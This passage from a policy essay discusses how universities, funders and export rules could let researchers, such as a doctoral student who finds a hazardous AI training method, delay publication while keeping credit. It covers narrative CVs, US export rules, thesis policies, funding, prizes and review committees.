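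Changing what committees do takes longer than signing a declaration such as DORA. ASCB's *Evolving DORA*, an article from a cell biology society that backs the declaration, cites a 2019 study of research-intensive universities in the United States and Canada. The study found that 40 per cent still mentioned the impact factor in their review, promotion and tenure documents.

One of the reformers' favourite tools is the narrative CV, in which researchers describe their contributions in prose instead of listing publications. Switzerland's main research funder, the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), has used a related format since 2022. SNSF's *External analysis completed* explains that applicants write short reports on their most significant contributions and name only a limited number of outputs. If the form has room for ten papers, a professor with fifty can withhold one without being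 disadvantaged, unless it was her best. The limit does little for a student with three papers, or for anyone else whose best result was withheld.

*Exploring the use of Résumé for Research and Innovation Narrative CVs*, by Ioppolo, Hampton and colleagues, provides some experimental evidence on whether narrative CVs change who gets hired. It reports a randomised trial in five real searches for postdoctoral researchers at the University of Cambridge in 2023. Panel members first ranked candidates using each person's cover letter and either a standard or a narrative CV, chosen at random. They then saw both CVs and ranked everyone again.

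The researchers interviewed 12 panel members afterwards. Nine said that having only the narrative CV would not have changed whom they shortlisted, and two didn't comment directly. The other would have shortlisted differently, because after seeing the standard CV they felt that a candidate had exaggerated in the narrative one. That is a bad sign for anyone hoping to use a narrative CV to describe a result that nobody can read.

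*Rethinking Academic Recruitment* (Ciampi, 2025) gives interim findings from the expanded trial, which covered 16 searches with 184 applicants. Panel members still thought narrative CVs had little effect on shortlisting, where they cared most about technical skills. The format also favoured people from a UK or European background, so it does poorly on openness to foreign nationals. The University of Cambridge team says on its website that it isn't yet clear whether the format changes how panels rank applicants. Panel members' accounts of their own decisions may also be wrong.

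In the blog post *Is the narrative CV dead already?*, Ellis (2026) argues that the real problem is what panels value, not the CV's format. Panels that value volume, seniority and prestige will look for them in a paragraph just as they did in a list, and AI can now write the paragraph with almost no effort. The Cambridge results so far fit this view, but they come from volunteers at one university, and CoARA's *Narrative CV* notes that most other studies have observed the format in use without a controlled comparison. For now, researchers can mention a withheld result in a narrative CV, but the format gives them no way to make a panel believe it.

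### How US rules favour publishing

American export rules can penalise researchers for withholding results. The rules control the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, but they exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results people ordinarily publish and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) traces the idea to a 1985 directive from the Reagan administration. Outside the exemption, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory counts as a "deemed export" and may require a licence, depending on the technology, the colleague's nationality and institution, and the intended use.

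The export-control exemption for fundamental research lasts only as long as the researcher intends to publish. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, technology within the scope of the export rules becomes subject to them once the researcher decides to restrict it. A student who posts her whole method online will generally need no licence, but if she keeps it within her laboratory, she may need one before a foreign labmate can help her test it. Many technologies need no licence for most countries, but she would have to ask the university's export office whether hers needs one.

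The exemption returns when the restrictions end. The regulation also allows temporary delays for patent checks and makes some provision for researchers who voluntarily submit their work to government review. It has no similar provision for researchers who choose to delay publication for safety. The Bureau could add one limited to a fixed period and named collaborators, though this would mean trusting universities with technology that the government might otherwise control.

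Such trust is politically unpopular. Mayer Brown describes growing pressure in Washington to narrow the exemption, particularly for work with Chinese institutions. Congress considered but did not pass a measure that would have required universities to track some researchers after they left and report any later work with certain foreign organisations.

These rules also limit what a funder can do. The University of California warns that research no longer counts as fundamental if a sponsor reviews it before publication with the aim of withholding the results. According to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*, a private confidentiality agreement between a researcher and a sponsor has the same effect, even if the contract doesn't mention it. A funder who wants risk reviews should therefore pay for the reviewers and let the researcher make the final decision on publication.

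Thesis rules cause a separate problem because they can stop students from using work they can't publish. Iowa State University's *Restrictions on Reporting Research Results* tells students not to include anything in a thesis that they can't make public by the final examination. Colorado State University's *Classified Research* keeps classified results out of a thesis until the student can freely share the procedures, data and analysis. The University of New Mexico's *Classified Research Policy* (2026) doesn't let students use classified data in a thesis at all.

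These rules make it very hard for a student to withhold work indefinitely, but they would allow many delays. A third-year student who holds a chapter back for a year can still publish it before her examination. Montana State requires a written plan before a graduate student joins restricted research that could affect her thesis. The plan must let her publish in due course or give her another way to finish the degree. An AI department could require the same kind of plan for any project that might produce something hazardous.

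### Money, prizes and jobs

A grant could include a fixed sum for an outside risk review, plus up to six months' salary or stipend if the reviewers advised a delay. This would be quick and easy to administer. It would also put part of the cost of the public risk into the project's budget, as Farquhar and colleagues proposed, without anyone having to price all of it.

People do not always use extra time as intended. Many US universities let new parents postpone their tenure decision. In 2018 Heather Antecol, Kelly Bedard and Jenna Stearns found that when leading economics departments gave this extension to fathers as well as mothers, men became more likely to get tenure there and women less likely. Men had apparently used the time to publish more. A researcher paid to delay a dangerous paper would probably also spend the months writing another. That would be welcome, because it would give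 her something to show an employer. The funder would still have to make sure people didn't invent dangers to get a paid extension.

Prizes remain useful to researchers who change employers because a hiring committee can recognise a prize without understanding the work behind it. Since 2014, USENIX and Facebook, now Meta, have offered the Internet Defense Prize for research that protects internet users. A similar prize could be useful in AI, since Zhang found more papers attacking AI systems than defending them. But such prizes usually go to published papers, so they do more to influence which topics researchers choose than to help someone who has withheld a result.

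There are also prizes for partly secret work. The US Department of Energy's Ernest Orlando Lawrence Award has a national security category, and its winners have included weapons scientists. Judges with access to the secret work can assess the details and publish a vague citation. The citation for such an AI prize would have to be even vaguer while the result remained dangerous, because an announcement can attract people to a secret, as the case of Google's quantum circuits showed. The prize would also come too late for someone applying for jobs that winter.

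Permanent staff posts would remove much of the pressure to publish. The structural genomics teams that Hill and Stein studied did better work on promising proteins when they depended less on publishing first. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute already employ researchers whose pay doesn't depend on how many papers they write. A university could create similar posts for people who test hazardous methods or build defences. But government posts often require a security clearance, and anyone who later wanted a professorship would have few papers to show. These jobs suit people who have already decided against an academic career, and it would be unfair to steer students into them before they have made that decision.

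### Who gives advice, and when

A check before a project starts can catch an obviously dangerous plan, but it can't anticipate every result, as the virologists found, and it depends on applicants describing their work honestly. For AI, it might be most useful for deciding in advance what to do if something goes wrong, including whom to call, who would pay for a delay, and what else could go into the student's thesis.

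She would then need someone to ask for advice. In 2021 Partnership on AI listed better access to expert reviewers and the creation of advisory bodies among the challenges it had not solved. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure such a body could use. A committee of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the subject would fill in a five-part form. The form would record who might misuse the material, how likely and how bad the harm would be, whether precautions could reduce it, how much to release, and when to review the decision.

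The committee would choose among full release, release with sensitive parts removed, release only to vetted people, and delayed release. It would publish a log entry listing its members, the kinds of material withheld and the date of the next review. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of that committee's members would have to be new. Navaie has not tested the procedure and describes the wider code it belongs to as a proposal that still needs trials.

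Publishing the log is good protection against abuse, but rivals can learn from an entry that a laboratory has found something. For the most sensitive results, the committee could publish only a count at first and add the details later. A standing panel would be faster than a new committee for every case. Several funders could share its cost, so that no adviser depended on the author's employer.

Researchers who find flaws in other people's systems need legal protection as well as advice, or some flaws will go unreported. The US Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's agreement cover some of these researchers. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a nonprofit announced in 2023, helps pay for lawyers when companies threaten researchers acting in good faith. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers,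 mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. A visiting student who tests a company's model has much less protection, and might reasonably decide that reporting a flaw isn't worth the risk to her visa.

### A doctoral student's year

Suppose the doctoral student discovers the dangerous training method in January of her third year, and it cuts the usual cost to about a hundredth. She had planned to make this the main chapter of her thesis, which is due in two and a half years. In September a rival group, working independently, publishes the same method.

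Under present rules, she may struggle to find anyone at her university whose job is to help. The ethics board is the obvious place to ask, but under US regulations, boards that review research on human subjects should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. The table compares her two present options with what could happen if her university, funder and field adopted the changes above.

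| | She publishes under present rules | She withholds under present rules | She withholds with the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Starts writing | Asks her supervisor, who isn't sure either | Deposits a dated fingerprint of the method and calls an adviser |
| March | Posts the method and code | Starts a different project | Has a signed statement from two referees who ran the code, and agrees to wait until the following January |
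| May | Submits the paper to a conference | Has nothing ready to submit | Submits a paper on how to detect the skill in small models |
| September | The rivals cite her | The rivals publish, and she has only her own files to show | The rivals publish, so the panel ends the delay and she posts her paper and the statement that week |
| December | Has a well-known paper and a chapter | Has half of a new project | Has two papers, a chapter and funding for the lost months |
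| Credit she keeps | Nearly all | Almost none | A share for the method and all of it for the detection paper |
| Detail she has released | Everything, since March | Nothing | The detection test since May, and the method since September |

The public gets the method in September in both of the last two columns, six months later than if she had published in March. The changes delay it no longer than silence would, but the delay hurts her career much less. Developers also get several months to use the detection test. The panel would have to make sure that the test didn't reveal the method. If it did, she would have nothing to submit in May either.

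If no rival had appeared, the panel would have had to reconsider the delay the following January. It could have let her publish in full, released the finding without the method, or extended the delay and given its reasons. A second year of delay would still have ended before her final examination, but a third would have run past it, and she would have needed the backup chapter in her thesis plan.

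A rough calculation shows why a fixed end date matters so much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone else publishes during a one-year delay, and that she then gets half the citations she would have had by publishing first. That is about what structural biologists lost when they came out eight months behind. Her expected citations, as a percentage of what immediate publication would have brought, are

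0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85

If she never publishes the method, the figure is zero. The 30% is invented, and AI papers may lose their value faster than protein structures do. But under these assumptions she would keep about half even if a rival were certain to publish. An end date therefore protects her far better than an indefinite promise of future recognition.

She would also have to settle the export question in January if any of her collaborators were foreign. An adviser could deal with this on the first day, and few students would think to ask about it.

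### Could the system go wrong?

Secret claims would tempt people to exaggerate. A student with a mediocre method might call it dangerous to avoid ordinary reviewers, and her department might welcome the attention. Referees who run the code should catch most false claims about performance, but danger is harder to measure. Navaie suggests random audits and public fingerprints of the key files, so that nobody can quietly replace them later. A committee could also refuse to give a withheld result more weight than a good published paper. Eventual publication is the best check, because researchers have reason to describe a method accurately if they know others will read it later. Committees should therefore be more suspicious of results that stay secret indefinitely.

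A small group of insiders could also end up deciding whose secret work gets credit. Few people can judge a new training method, and many of them have worked together or want to hire each other's students. They may trust a laboratory they know and ask a stranger for more proof. Publishing the panel members' names, allowing appeals and choosing referees from several countries would help. Reserving places for people outside the leading laboratories would help too, though they might know less about the newest methods. Some favouritism would remain, as in ordinary peer review, but rejected authors would find it harder to prove because outsiders couldn't read the work.

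Someone else may find the method. The GCHQ mathematicians had a lead of a few years over the academics, while Google's lead with its quantum circuits lasted about two months. AI researchers should probably expect a lead closer to two months for a method on a popular topic. If nobody is building a defence in the meantime, the panel should be quicker to let the author publish, because she would be giving up credit for very little benefit. Any delay should end automatically when a rival publishes the same details.

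Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes. The botulinum discoverers' claim looked much less alarming once outsiders had the sequence. Two careful referees can't replace a whole field, but they may check a withheld paper more thoroughly than many published papers are checked. Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want) and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample was so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Anyone can still test those ten papers, but further checking of a withheld method depends on a panel remembering to reopen the file.
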